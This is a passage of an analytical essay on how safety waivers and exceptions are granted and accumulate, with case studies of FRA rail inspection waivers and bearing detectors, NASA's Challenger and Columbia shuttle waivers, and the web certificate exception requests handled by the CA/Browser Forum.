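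This waiver would trade some of the sanction, S, for more information. Its value depends on which incidents a report can excuse, because FRA would lose little by excusing a near miss that nobody would otherwise have reported, but more by excusing one that a supervisor would have caught anyway. In 2024, regulators were still having limited success getting railroads to sign up for confidential reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Trackside Sensor Didn’t Catch Burning Rail Bearing in Ohio*.

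### A stricter test, and lawsuits over delay

In October 2024 FRA proposed definitions for both parts of its legal test for waivers, "public interest" and "consistent with railroad safety". To meet the safety part, an applicant would have to supply an analysis showing that operations would be at least as safe with the waiver as without it. A petition whose only stated benefit was lower costs would probably fail the public interest part. Applicants would also have to consult unions and other affected groups before filing, which FRA's January 2023 guidance only recommended. FRA expected that a request to reduce visual inspections would generally fail unless the applicant could show that a new technology made up for the lost safety.

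In early November, AAR sued FRA in several courts for failing to decide on waiver requests, including some for improved braking and signalling systems. FRA's own regulations require a decision within nine months, according to Progressive Railroading's *AAR challenges FRA's inaction on waivers* (2024), and AAR wanted the courts to rule the delays unlawful. Such delays keep existing rules in force, but they hold up safer methods as well as bad ideas.

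The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) withdrew its proposal on 31 December, two weeks before the comment period was due to end. It cited the existing guidance and a lack of resources, and said it might propose something similar later. The withdrawal left the legal test undefined and consultation optional.

Some of the delays outlasted the lawsuits by at least a year. In December 2025 FRA still had not decided whether to renew waivers that had expired in 2022 for two commuter railroads, New Jersey Transit and Philadelphia's SEPTA. It also had not answered Norfolk Southern's request to reconsider a 2022 refusal. However, FRA answered AAR's next large petition in just over seven months.

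### Machines in place of some track inspections

Federal rules require railroads to inspect most busy track by eye twice a week. Inspectors walk the line or drive along it in a vehicle fitted with rail wheels. A track geometry measurement system does part of this work with instruments mounted on a special car or an ordinary freight train. It measures the distance between the rails, their alignment and their level, and can find small faults that people miss.

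In *TGMS Waiver Petition*, Gordon (2025), AAR's associate general counsel, asked FRA in April 2025 to let railroads combine monthly machine inspections with two visual inspections a month. Track that had received about 104 visual inspections a year would then receive 24. He argued that machines would find defects earlier, fewer workers would be at risk on active tracks, and trains would wait less often for inspections.

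Gordon's main evidence came from test programmes that FRA had allowed since 2018. On the track involved, machines found 3.08 geometry defects per 100 miles before the tests and 0.24 over the life of the programmes, a fall of about 92 percent. He also cited a federal appeals court's summary of FRA's findings on BNSF, where the machines had identified 200 defects for every one that visual inspection found.

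These figures strongly support running the machines often. They are much weaker evidence on whether railroads can safely send out fewer inspectors, because a railroad could add the machines and keep the inspectors. The 92 percent fall covers only the kind of defect the machines measure. In the decision that followed, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) noted that several railroads had never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during the tests. An advisory group met 11 times to discuss the results and disbanded in March 2024 without agreeing on a recommendation.

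FRA received 34 comments on the petition. Railroads, business groups and some members of Congress supported it. Unions, other elected officials, and associations of state safety managers and rail passengers opposed it. Track inspectors described problems that experienced people find, especially at switches. Opponents also objected to how long railroads would have to deal with a defect. The track workers' union says that machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects and that the other 74 percent need a human. The union's members would lose work under the waiver, and its percentages do not measure how dangerous the different defects are. But FRA's rules for the waiver do confirm that the machines don't cover every kind of defect, since the defect limits count only faults in the track's geometry.

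Worn rail is not one of those faults. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed at Joplin, Montana, killing three people, and investigators attributed the derailment partly to worn rail and other defects in BNSF's track. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that investigators found the company's inspector had probably missed the defects because of his workload. Both sides could cite the accident, railroads to argue that visual inspection fails and unions to argue that there are too few inspectors.

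On 5 December 2025 FRA granted part of what AAR wanted, for five years, and opened the waiver to all railroads. It tightened almost every term:

| | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe geometry defects per 100 miles | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Return to normal visual inspections if over a limit | After two consecutive months | From the next inspection week |
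| Time to act on an ordinary defect | 72 hours after the inspection | 24 hours after a reviewer confirms the data |
| Time to act on a severe defect | 48 hours after the inspection | Immediately after a reviewer confirms the data |

A severe defect here is one that would force the railroad to lower the track's speed rating by two or more classes. The track in the tests had averaged 3.08 defects per 100 miles before the programmes began, so it would have met AAR's limit without any improvement, but not FRA's lower limits.

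The best defence of waivers is that they let companies try better methods, and FRA designed this one to produce evidence. Railroads must send monthly data on inspections, defects and derailments, which FRA will publish with its own analysis. They must report any derailment on the track within 24 hours. FRA can run its own measuring cars over the same lines to check the figures, and can suspend the waiver for a railroad even if that railroad has met every condition. It also told railroads not to make their defect counts look better by slowing trains just before a measuring run. The offshore regulator, by contrast, did not track how many requests for exceptions it received.

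The trial could still miss harm from cutting visual inspections, because each railroad starts monthly machine inspections at about the same time and better machine results could hide the harm. Only geometry defects, the kind that machines find, can trigger a return to two visual inspections a week. The reports might show an increase in loose or broken parts, but that increase wouldn't trigger any automatic response. Railroads can also use the waiver without collecting data on earlier detection, fewer injuries or better efficiency, the three benefits that AAR had claimed.

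CSX planned to start using the waiver on 1 July 2026, on more than 3,000 miles of route, according to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. The waiver took effect on Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August. Trains have derailed just west of the city four times this year, twice since that date. The railroad told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines as an extra check, so neither the derailments nor safe running there would be evidence about the effect of reducing inspections. FRA wrote in its decision that data from a railroad that keeps all its visual inspections cannot show that cutting them is safe.

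### East Palestine and the bearing detectors

FRA could set terms for track inspections because a federal rule already required the inspections. No federal rule required or regulated the trackside detectors that warn of overheating wheel bearings, so a railroad that wanted fewer alarms did not need a waiver. Roll Call (2024) reported that railroads installed the detectors voluntarily and chose different alarm temperatures.

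On 3 February 2023 a bearing failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train at East Palestine, Ohio, and 38 cars derailed. Three tank cars of flammable and combustible materials broke open, a fire spread, and officials ordered about 2,000 residents to evacuate. Three days later a contractor deliberately breached five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a flammable gas, because the officials in charge wrongly believed one might explode.

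The train had passed three detectors in its last 30 miles. The first recorded nothing unusual. By the time the train reached the second, at Salem, a surveillance camera had filmed the bearing on fire, but the detector measured only 103°F above the air temperature, below the 170°F threshold for Norfolk Southern's crew alarm. The reading triggered a low-priority alert at a remote desk, where the analyst was busy with more urgent ones. The third detector, at East Palestine, measured at least 253°F and sounded the alarm. The bearing broke off less than a minute later, as the crew was stopping the train.

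The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, found that the analyst could not have prevented the derailment. The railroad's procedures called only for continued monitoring after a reading like Salem's, and the next detector was about 19 miles away. FRA's investigation also pointed to the railroad's procedures and inadequate staffing, according to Progressive Railroading's *FRA issues final investigative report on NS train derailment in Ohio* (2024).

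A Norfolk Southern executive testified that the company had based its alarm thresholds on experience and on AAR standards. But an AAR official testified that the association's definition of an overheated bearing determines when a railroad can bill a car's owner for the repair. The NTSB doubted that a billing definition was a suitable basis for preventing accidents (findings reprinted in NTSB, 2025). The definition suited the interchange system, in which railroads constantly repair one another's cars, but Norfolk Southern had used it for a different purpose. Railroads otherwise set their thresholds by weighing the risk of a failed bearing against the cost of stopping trains unnecessarily.

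An AAR circular did recommend placing detectors no more than 40 miles apart on key routes, or using other technology that gave "an equivalent level of protection". The detectors before East Palestine were well within that limit. But the bearing went from a normal reading to complete failure in about 30 miles, so with detectors 40 miles apart, it could have failed before reaching the next one.

After the accident, the six largest railroads promised to space their detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature. Fortune (2024) pointed out that these steps probably would not have changed the outcome, because Norfolk Southern already used the 170°F threshold and the three detectors were already about 15 miles apart on average. The promises may have helped on railroads with higher thresholds or wider gaps, but an average still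 allows a long gap where a detector is needed. The NTSB thought the maximum distance was more useful.

Two more Norfolk Southern derailments that year had little to do with thresholds. In May, a detector in New Castle, Pennsylvania, correctly measured a bearing at 253°F, but workers had put two parts back in the wrong positions during maintenance, and no alert reached the remote desk or sounded in the cab. In July, a crew near Elliston, Virginia, stopped for an alarm and confirmed that the bearing was hot. The railroad then had them move the train to a siding about 13 miles away, and it derailed on the way. Norfolk Southern later limited how far and how fast crews could move cars with hot bearings, but the change applied only to its own trains.

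The NTSB counted 69 accidents from overheated bearings between 2020 and 2023, more than from any other mechanical or electrical cause. It recommended that FRA study hot-bearing detectors and then set minimum standards for alarm temperatures, spacing, maintenance and the response to an alarm. Michael Rush, head of safety at the Association of American Railroads, replied in *Railroads to Review NTSB Findings, Consider Next Steps* (2024) that railroads had already made substantial improvements across the industry and would consider what else to do.

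FRA had issued safety advisories, which recommend but do not require, and asked an advisory committee to describe the industry's best practices. FRA told the NTSB in January 2025 that the committee would then consider whether new regulations were necessary. This process is slow, and an advisory committee had already failed to agree on track inspections. The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism found that FRA had fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations the NTSB made to it from 2015 to 2024, The Independent reported.

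Congress has not settled the matter either. A bill to set standards for detectors stalled in the Senate after the derailment. In May 2026 a House committee approved a later version, the Railway Safety Act, as part of a transport funding bill. In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, AAR's president, Ian Jefferies, objects that fixed federal mandates would raise costs without any proven safety benefit. He said 2025 had been the industry's safest year on several measures, with record lows in derailments and equipment-caused accidents.

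## The Space Shuttle: waivers granted by the organisation that needed them

NASA is a US government agency, not an industry body, but it wrote its own engineering requirements, checked its own compliance and granted its own waivers, much as a self-regulating industry does. It lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven. Two public inquiries then read the internal memos and questioned managers, which is why much more is known about these waivers than about the offshore drilling exceptions.

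### A joint that broke the rule

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them from steel segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings. The first ring had to hold back the burning gas, and the second was a backup. Under NASA's programme requirements of June 1977, most shuttle systems needed this kind of protection. They had to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely if a part failed.

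The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a 1977 test in which engineers pumped water into a booster case, expecting the pressure to tighten the joint. Instead the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, enough to threaten the backup ring's contact with the metal. Thiokol did not expect the movement to cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more warnings, in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either.

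NASA kept listing the joint as having a working backup until December 1982. Marshall's managers then accepted that the second ring might not seal once the pressure had reached 40 percent of its maximum, which meant the joint was not fail-safe. On 28 March 1983 Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver of the fail-safe requirement. A shuttle was due to fly a week later, and the commission's interviews with two other managers indicated that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection, and recalled that people in the programme thought the boosters were among the least worrying parts of the shuttle.

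Several managers believed the second ring would still work unless a joint's parts fit together unusually badly. The waiver omitted this assumption, so nobody had to prove it.

### From unexpected damage to an accepted limit

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, NASA and Thiokol calculated how much damage a ring could withstand.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
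| November 1981 | Gas eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded main rings in two joints | Managers accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring had sealed in a laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985, with the joints at 53°F | Gas passed main rings and heated a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
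| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 inches | Marshall imposed a launch constraint |

In 1984, managers accepted a limit that left a margin of about 5 percent between the worst erosion they predicted and the worst they had tested. Later tests widened the margin by showing that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. But the prediction assumed that the main ring would seal, and in April 1985 a main ring failed to seal.

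NASA's leak test was probably making the damage more common. Technicians blew air between the two rings, which could leave holes in the protective putty, and those holes later focused hot gas on the rubber. After NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 percent, then to 88 percent at 200 pounds. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

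### Six waivers in a row

Under Marshall's rules, a launch constraint on a critical part stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not recur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed the constraint in July 1985 and then waived it for each of the next six flights. He was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch.

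Mulloy testified that the constraint required his team to present the latest damage at each readiness review and show that it was within their experience. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any review briefing. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center. Marshall did not do so, and the commission found that neither the programme manager there nor the senior headquarters official for space flight knew of the six waivers.

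In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell gave 17 reasons for closing this one, although his team was still looking for a solution. Asked why, he told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake and said he had rejected the request. Because of the entry, the constraint did not come up before the seventh flight, and Challenger launched on 28 January without a waiver.

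The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but a joint between segments failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the damage had disproved the erosion analysis for one kind of joint, the analysis for the other was suspect too. Mulloy replied that a weaker leak test explained the nozzle failure, and that the joints between segments already had the stronger test.

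Comparing each flight with recent experience also hid the effect of cold. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch. On earlier flights, joints between segments had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of the damaged flights, which showed no pattern. They needed the undamaged flights as well to see the effect of cold, but a review of the latest anomaly gave them no reason to include those.

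### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the launch decision. A group sees a result that it did not expect from the design, analyses it and judges it tolerable. When the next flight succeeds, the tolerated result becomes the baseline for judging later results. Each step is small, so people can end up far from the original requirement without feeling that they have broken a rule.

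Vaughan began by looking for misconduct. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she recalls choosing the three most controversial apparent violations and finding that all three complied with NASA's rules. The Rogers Commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, the official history of Marshall, it concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The commission's evidence also shows that Marshall broke at least one rule by not reporting the constraint to Johnson.

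Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan's explanation relied on culture when it should have relied on power. Some of the engineers who worked most closely on the seals had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F or warmer. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company changed its position. The commission concluded that Thiokol did so to accommodate a major customer.

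Perrow's objection fits that night better than Vaughan's theory, which is more useful for the years before, when the engineers had also accepted some of the reasons for flying. Boisjoly himself testified that one set of tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing under normal conditions. If Vaughan is right that Mulloy was entitled to waive his own constraint, punishing him would not have solved the problem, because his successor would have had the same authority and the same launch schedule.

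### How waivers accumulate

An organisation that keeps granting waivers can end up with a very large number in force, even if it never grants them faster. If it grants *a* waivers a year and each lasts *L* years, the number in force levels off at:

N = a × L

Suppose a programme grants 100 waivers a year and each lasts three years (invented figures). After three years, 300 waivers are in force. The total then stays at 300, because 100 expire each year as 100 new ones are granted. If waivers never expire, 2,000 are in force after 20 years and the total is still rising.

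An expiry date helps only if someone is willing to refuse renewals. If the programme renews half its three-year waivers once, the average life rises to 4.5 years and the total to 450. If it renews all of them every time, the total grows as though they had no expiry date. Mulloy's waivers each covered one flight, but he renewed them every time.

The shuttle programme kept a list of components whose failure could be dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 entries in the most serious categories, in which a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233, or 77 percent, had waivers, which NASA granted whenever it could not redesign or replace the component. NASA had left more than 36 percent of the waivers, or at least 1,160, unreviewed for ten years. Reviewing all of them once a decade would have meant about 323 reviews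 a year.

A waiver on this list did not necessarily mean that a part was defective. Some parts of a spacecraft cannot have a backup, so NASA had to accept the risk of their failing or not fly. But in 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which audited NASA's risk assessments after Challenger, found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers. The written justifications seemed biased towards proving the design safe.

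### Why reviewing them singly is not enough

Many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each waiver adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the shuttle on any flight (another invented figure). A manager could reasonably approve any one of them. But if the risks are independent, 300 such waivers add about 0.3 percent per flight, and 2,000 add about 2 percent, or one loss in 50 flights. A manager who judges each request separately would not see this total, because each one adds the same small risk.

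The combined risk of several waivers can be greater if their justifications depend on each other. In 1983 NASA waived the requirement for a dependable backup ring in the booster joint, on the grounds that the main ring would hold. In 1985 it accepted damage to the main ring, partly because the backup would hold. Each decision relied on the ring that the other gave reason to doubt. Cold also made the rubber slower to spring back, so the same weather could disable both rings.

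Someone has to look at all the waivers together to catch such problems. The Columbia board found that no office or person in the programme was responsible for assessing total risk above the level of individual subsystems. From 2001 the programme no longer required Boeing, which carried out the hazard analyses, to consider the shuttle as a whole. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) had already warned that past success did not rule out significant problems in the programme's procedures.

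### Columbia and the foam

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up. Foam had struck shuttles throughout the programme's 22 years, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. A large piece had come off two flights earlier, but managers did not discuss it at Columbia's readiness review.

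The board's criticism of waivers therefore went beyond the cause of this accident. Managers could excuse a hazard without a new waiver by deciding that it was not a safety problem. The tracking database included only the foam strikes that the programme had formally declared anomalies, which hid the trend. Before Challenger, the booster project had likewise not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not send the programme the reports that would have tracked the erosion from flight to flight.

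During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, and then expected the engineers to show without the pictures that the shuttle was in danger. The board said this inverted the burden of proof.

### An owner for the requirements

The shuttle's safety staff had little power to resist waivers. The programme bought their services from NASA's field centres, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at important stages of the safety process, and had to assess his own work independently.

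The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority, responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". Programme managers would still control the budget and schedule, but would have to ask the authority for waivers. A safety office that only gives advice can be overruled, whereas an authority that owns the requirements can refuse to change them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as quoted by the aviation journalist Warwick.

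The board took the idea partly from the US Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme to prevent flooding. SUBSAFE managers cannot adjust a requirement without approval from both the body that owns the requirement and the body that verifies compliance, and the programme grants few waivers. The Navy's reactor programme also separates technical authority from programme management, and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Both programmes also had intensive training and more protection from budget pressure, so the board could not isolate how much their safety records owed to who granted waivers.

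### What NASA did

NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers responsible for particular systems. In 2006 it began exercising the authority through engineers at its field centres, outside the programme's chain of command.

*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that NASA had also reviewed its old waivers over two years and reduced them from nearly 6,000 to about 500. The count covered all waivers, not just those for the most critical parts. Most of those in force in 2003 dated from an earlier purge after the Challenger accident. Many of the waivers NASA now removed were duplicates, or covered parts that it had redesigned or no longer flew. The shorter list helped managers see the remaining risks more clearly, but the size of the reduction does not measure how much safer the shuttle became.

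Outside reviewers disagreed about the wider reforms. The panel that NASA convened to judge its return to flight found that the agency had completed 12 of 15 recommended improvements (Kestenbaum, 2005, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*). In an appendix, some members wrote that NASA still suffered from "smugness substituting for knowledge". According to criticism published by SpaceRef, an early launch date had driven many decisions about how to carry out the board's recommendations. These judgments covered NASA's whole response, not just the technical authority.

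A clearer test of the authority came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery until NASA had fixed another source of foam debris. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the person who made the decision, and he had to explain himself publicly, but he could still overrule it while having a schedule to keep.

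Discovery returned safely, and NASA flew the shuttle until 2011 without losing another crew, completing 22 flights after Columbia. The programme had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, so even if nothing had improved, it would have had about a two in three chance of completing the next 22 without a loss.

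## Website certificates: exception requests decided in public

The rules for website certificates are a security standard for infrastructure the whole web shares, not a safety standard for machinery, but they are a useful comparison because they govern a software industry whose requests for exceptions are public. Unlike NASA's booster managers, who waived their own launch constraint, payment companies that wanted relief from the certificate rules in 2016 had to justify their requests on public mailing lists to browser makers, who had no payment terminals to keep running.

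### What a certificate authority does

When somebody opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor, so the site presents a certificate, a digital file that links its web address to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority issues and digitally signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, known as a root store, and its browser accepts certificates from any of them.

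If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's address, and he can divert customers to a copy of the bank's site, their browsers will show no warning while he collects their passwords. This can happen even if the bank has never dealt with that authority, so one careless authority can endanger any website. The shared risk is more direct than the one chemical companies faced after Bhopal.

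### Two classes of voters

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the industry's Baseline Requirements. The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* disclaim any regulatory power over its members. They also divide the voters into two classes, and a ballot passes only with support from both:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate authorities;
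- at least 50 percent plus one of the votes cast by browser makers.

At least one member of each class must vote in favour, and more than half of the active members must take part. Members vote on a public mailing list.

The authorities outnumber the browser makers. In a May 2024 ballot, 21 authorities voted but only three browser makers, Apple, Google and Mozilla (Zacharopoulos, 2024, *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022*). If all votes were counted together, the authorities would always win. Because the two groups' votes are counted separately, two browser makers out of four can block a rule that every authority wants. Until a change to the voting rules proposed by the CA/Browser Forum (2007), half the browser votes were enough to pass a ballot. The authorities have a veto too, since eight of 21 could defeat a rule that every browser maker wants. On the refinery fatigue committee, by contrast,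 the companies had enough votes to carry a ballot alone.

Website owners, who have to replace faulty certificates, have no class of their own. They can join discussions as "interested parties" but cannot vote.

Browser makers also have power outside the Forum, because each sets the conditions for its own root store. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires authorities to follow the Baseline Requirements and pass outside audits every year, and its own policy prevails where it conflicts with the Baseline Requirements. A browser maker can stop trusting an authority that breaks the rules. If a major browser does this, the authority has little left to sell to public websites. A railroad also denies market access when it refuses a defective freight car, but the refusal affects only that car.

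### Revocation deadlines and public reports

An authority that discovers a faulty certificate must revoke it, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. The Baseline Requirements allow 24 hours for some faults and five days for others. The website's owner has to install a replacement within that time or risk an outage, so the deadline mostly burdens the authority's paying customers.

An authority that breaks any of these rules must publish an incident report that gives the timeline, the cause and the steps it will take to prevent a repeat. These reports appear on Bugzilla, the website where Mozilla tracks software faults. Anyone can ask questions there, and the authority has to answer them. If it misses a revocation deadline, it must file a separate report on the delay. Unlike the nuclear utilities, certificate authorities have to discuss their failures in front of customers and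 competitors.

### Payment terminals that needed SHA-1

To sign a certificate, an authority uses a mathematical function to reduce it to a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint. SHA-1 is an old function of this kind. By 2015, experts expected attackers would eventually be able to produce two different certificates with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. An attacker could then obtain a signature on a harmless certificate and attach it to a forged one for someone else's website.

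In October 2015 the Forum debated a ballot to let authorities keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016. Sleevi (2015) of Google argued in *Ballot 152* that attacks on SHA-1 mainly threatened new certificates, because the attacker must choose part of the content before the authority signs it. He cited a 2008 paper that showed how to exploit the same weakness in an older hash function. A company that requested a new SHA-1 certificate was therefore asking others to accept some of the risk.

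The deadline did not change. Certificate authorities had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, and browsers would accept existing ones until they expired or 1 January 2017, whichever came first, according to CIO's *Outdated payment terminals exempted by Mozilla from SHA-1 certificate ban*.

Worldpay, a payment processor, missed the deadline, which the industry had set years earlier. According to SecurityWeek, Worldpay's certificate authority, Symantec, told browser makers that Worldpay had forgotten to renew some certificates and that more than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working without nine new ones. The old certificates were due to expire on 28 February, and Worldpay asked for an exception less than two weeks before it needed an answer.

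Mozilla allowed the exception to avoid disrupting people who used the terminals. It required Symantec to disclose the certificates fully and to issue them only to help Worldpay move to the newer method, SHA-2. It also said that other browser makers might still treat the certificates as violations. Because the request came late, Mozilla had to choose between weakening a security rule and letting shops lose card payments. Mozilla invited other companies with the same problem to come forward sooner.

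More payment companies needed SHA-1 certificates. In June 2016, Google proposed a standard way to apply for an exception (Whalley, 2016, *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*). A certificate authority would submit details to help browser makers judge the risk, with no guarantee of approval. In practice, applicants also published the exact certificates they wanted signed so that outsiders could inspect them first. Symantec reported that one set matched the certificates it was replacing except for serial numbers and dates, which left an attacker little room to insert chosen content.

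The procedure said that no exceptional certificate could last beyond 31 December 2016. But TSYS, a payment processor that applied in July, obtained an expiry date of 10 February 2017, because the end of December is one of the busiest times of year for card payments. In October a larger processor, First Data, asked for 15 March 2017. In *SHA-1 exception request*, the public discussion of First Data's application, a reviewer objected that the procedure did not permit this, and First Data cited the TSYS exception as a precedent. Offshore drillers had also learned from one another's approvals, but here everyone could see the precedent and argue about it.

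First Data had 300,000 terminals that still needed SHA-1. Lamb (2016) wrote in *SHA-1 exception First Data* that these belonged to about a quarter of its customers, who had missed a deadline in June and then a second one. He thought the moral hazard was greater than with TSYS because another extension would reward people for ignoring deadlines. Coclin (2016) passed on First Data's explanation in *SHA-1 exception request* that it had updated its own systems but other companies made and maintained most of the terminals.

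In *SHA-1 exception request*, Ayer (2016) asked how many terminals needed only a software update and what a shop had to do to install it, and Mozilla's representative, Markham (2016), asked whether First Data could use one of the authorities' old root certificates that browsers no longer trusted. Using such a certificate would have kept the risk away from ordinary websites.

On 18 October Coclin, who represented Symantec, stopped seeking a later end date because two of the four browser makers would not approve one. Mozilla and Google had approved the certificates, but only until 31 December. First Data complained that this did little for merchants, whose holiday payments and returns continued into January. First Data got a waiver with a firm end date after a week or two of public questioning. Worldpay had obtained its waiver in a hurry eight months earlier.

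### DigiCert and the court order

On 29 July 2024 DigiCert, a large certificate authority, reported a mistake in how it checked that customers controlled their web addresses. In one type of check, the customer adds a random value from DigiCert to the address's technical records, as SecurityWeek explains. For about five years, DigiCert had sometimes left out the underscore required before the value. DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates.

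According to DigiCert's public incident report (Rowley, 2024), the company filed its first report at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but took until 22:36 to assemble the list of certificates and notify customers. It counted the 24 hours from the later time and at first rejected every request for more time.

One customer, Alegeus Technologies, whose websites give people access to healthcare accounts, asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that can be granted without hearing the other side. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from a CA/Browser Forum meeting, summarises Alegeus's argument that revocation would harm millions of consumers and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits, that the error was DigiCert's, and that a week's delay would hurt nobody. The court granted the order about an hour after Alegeus filed, according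 to DigiCert's lawyers, and before DigiCert could respond.

DigiCert said the order covered a single certificate, though one critic put the number at 70. Less than an hour after the court acted, DigiCert extended the deadline for all its customers, to 3 August at the latest. It revoked 83,267 certificates in five days instead of one.

The order can explain only a small part of that delay. DigiCert had already spent hours discussing the danger to critical infrastructure with customers and browser makers. In its notice to customers, DigiCert (2024) said that some of them could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services, and invited requests for delay in "exceptional circumstances". It received many requests, and customers most often cited a lack of time. Some had never seen the warning or had taken it for a fraudulent email, and most still replaced certificates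 by hand.

On 1 August DigiCert's staff gave up trying to judge the requests and let every customer who had not already finished wait. The company later conceded that most customers probably had no exceptional circumstances, and said it did not know how many did. It wrote that after making an exception for one customer, it could not sort the others quickly enough to refuse them.

DigiCert also had commercial reasons to delay revocation. When an authority revokes a certificate on time, it causes an outage for a customer who can move to a competitor, while most of the people endangered by a late revocation are not its customers.

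Nobody officially granted DigiCert a waiver, but the company in effect excused itself. Google's Chrome team said it had told DigiCert that Chrome had no authority to grant exceptions to requirements that no single organisation owned. It had left DigiCert to weigh the risks, and required a public report explaining the decision if revocation was late. The team also accepted that customers faced real difficulties, and said it would not take enforcement action over this delay alone.

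Mozilla's guidance at the time required an authority to justify a delay by showing why its situation was exceptional. Saying that the certificates posed no security risk was not an acceptable justification. But the guidance also left the record incomplete. When a participant asked what risk the delay had created for the public, DigiCert called it a trap question and gave no estimate.

The public questioning had some effect. DigiCert's only corrective action, support for a system that tells customers' software to renew early, had a due date in January 2038. After readers noticed this, DigiCert changed the date to December 2024. Staff of a rival authority, Sectigo, pressed DigiCert to promise never to delay deliberately again, but it would not. Competitors have an interest in embarrassing one another, but that also makes them more persistent than an engineer on a friendly peer visit.

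The court order worried people more than the delay itself, because a court had suspended part of the standard at a customer's request rather than helping to enforce it. Slides from the Forum's March 2025 meeting called such orders an "existential threat" and suggested requiring certificate authorities to contest them, or publishing the names of customers who seek them. DigiCert's contract already allowed immediate revocation, but the judge had ruled before DigiCert could point this out.

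### Removing Entrust

A month before DigiCert's mistake, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. Entrust had voted on a Forum ballot as recently as May.

In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google attributed its decision to six years of compliance failures at Entrust, the company's unkept promises to improve and its lack of measurable progress after public incident reports. Google did not claim that criminals had used an Entrust certificate. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traced persistent problems back to 2020. Many of the failures were late revocations, according to the commentary *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

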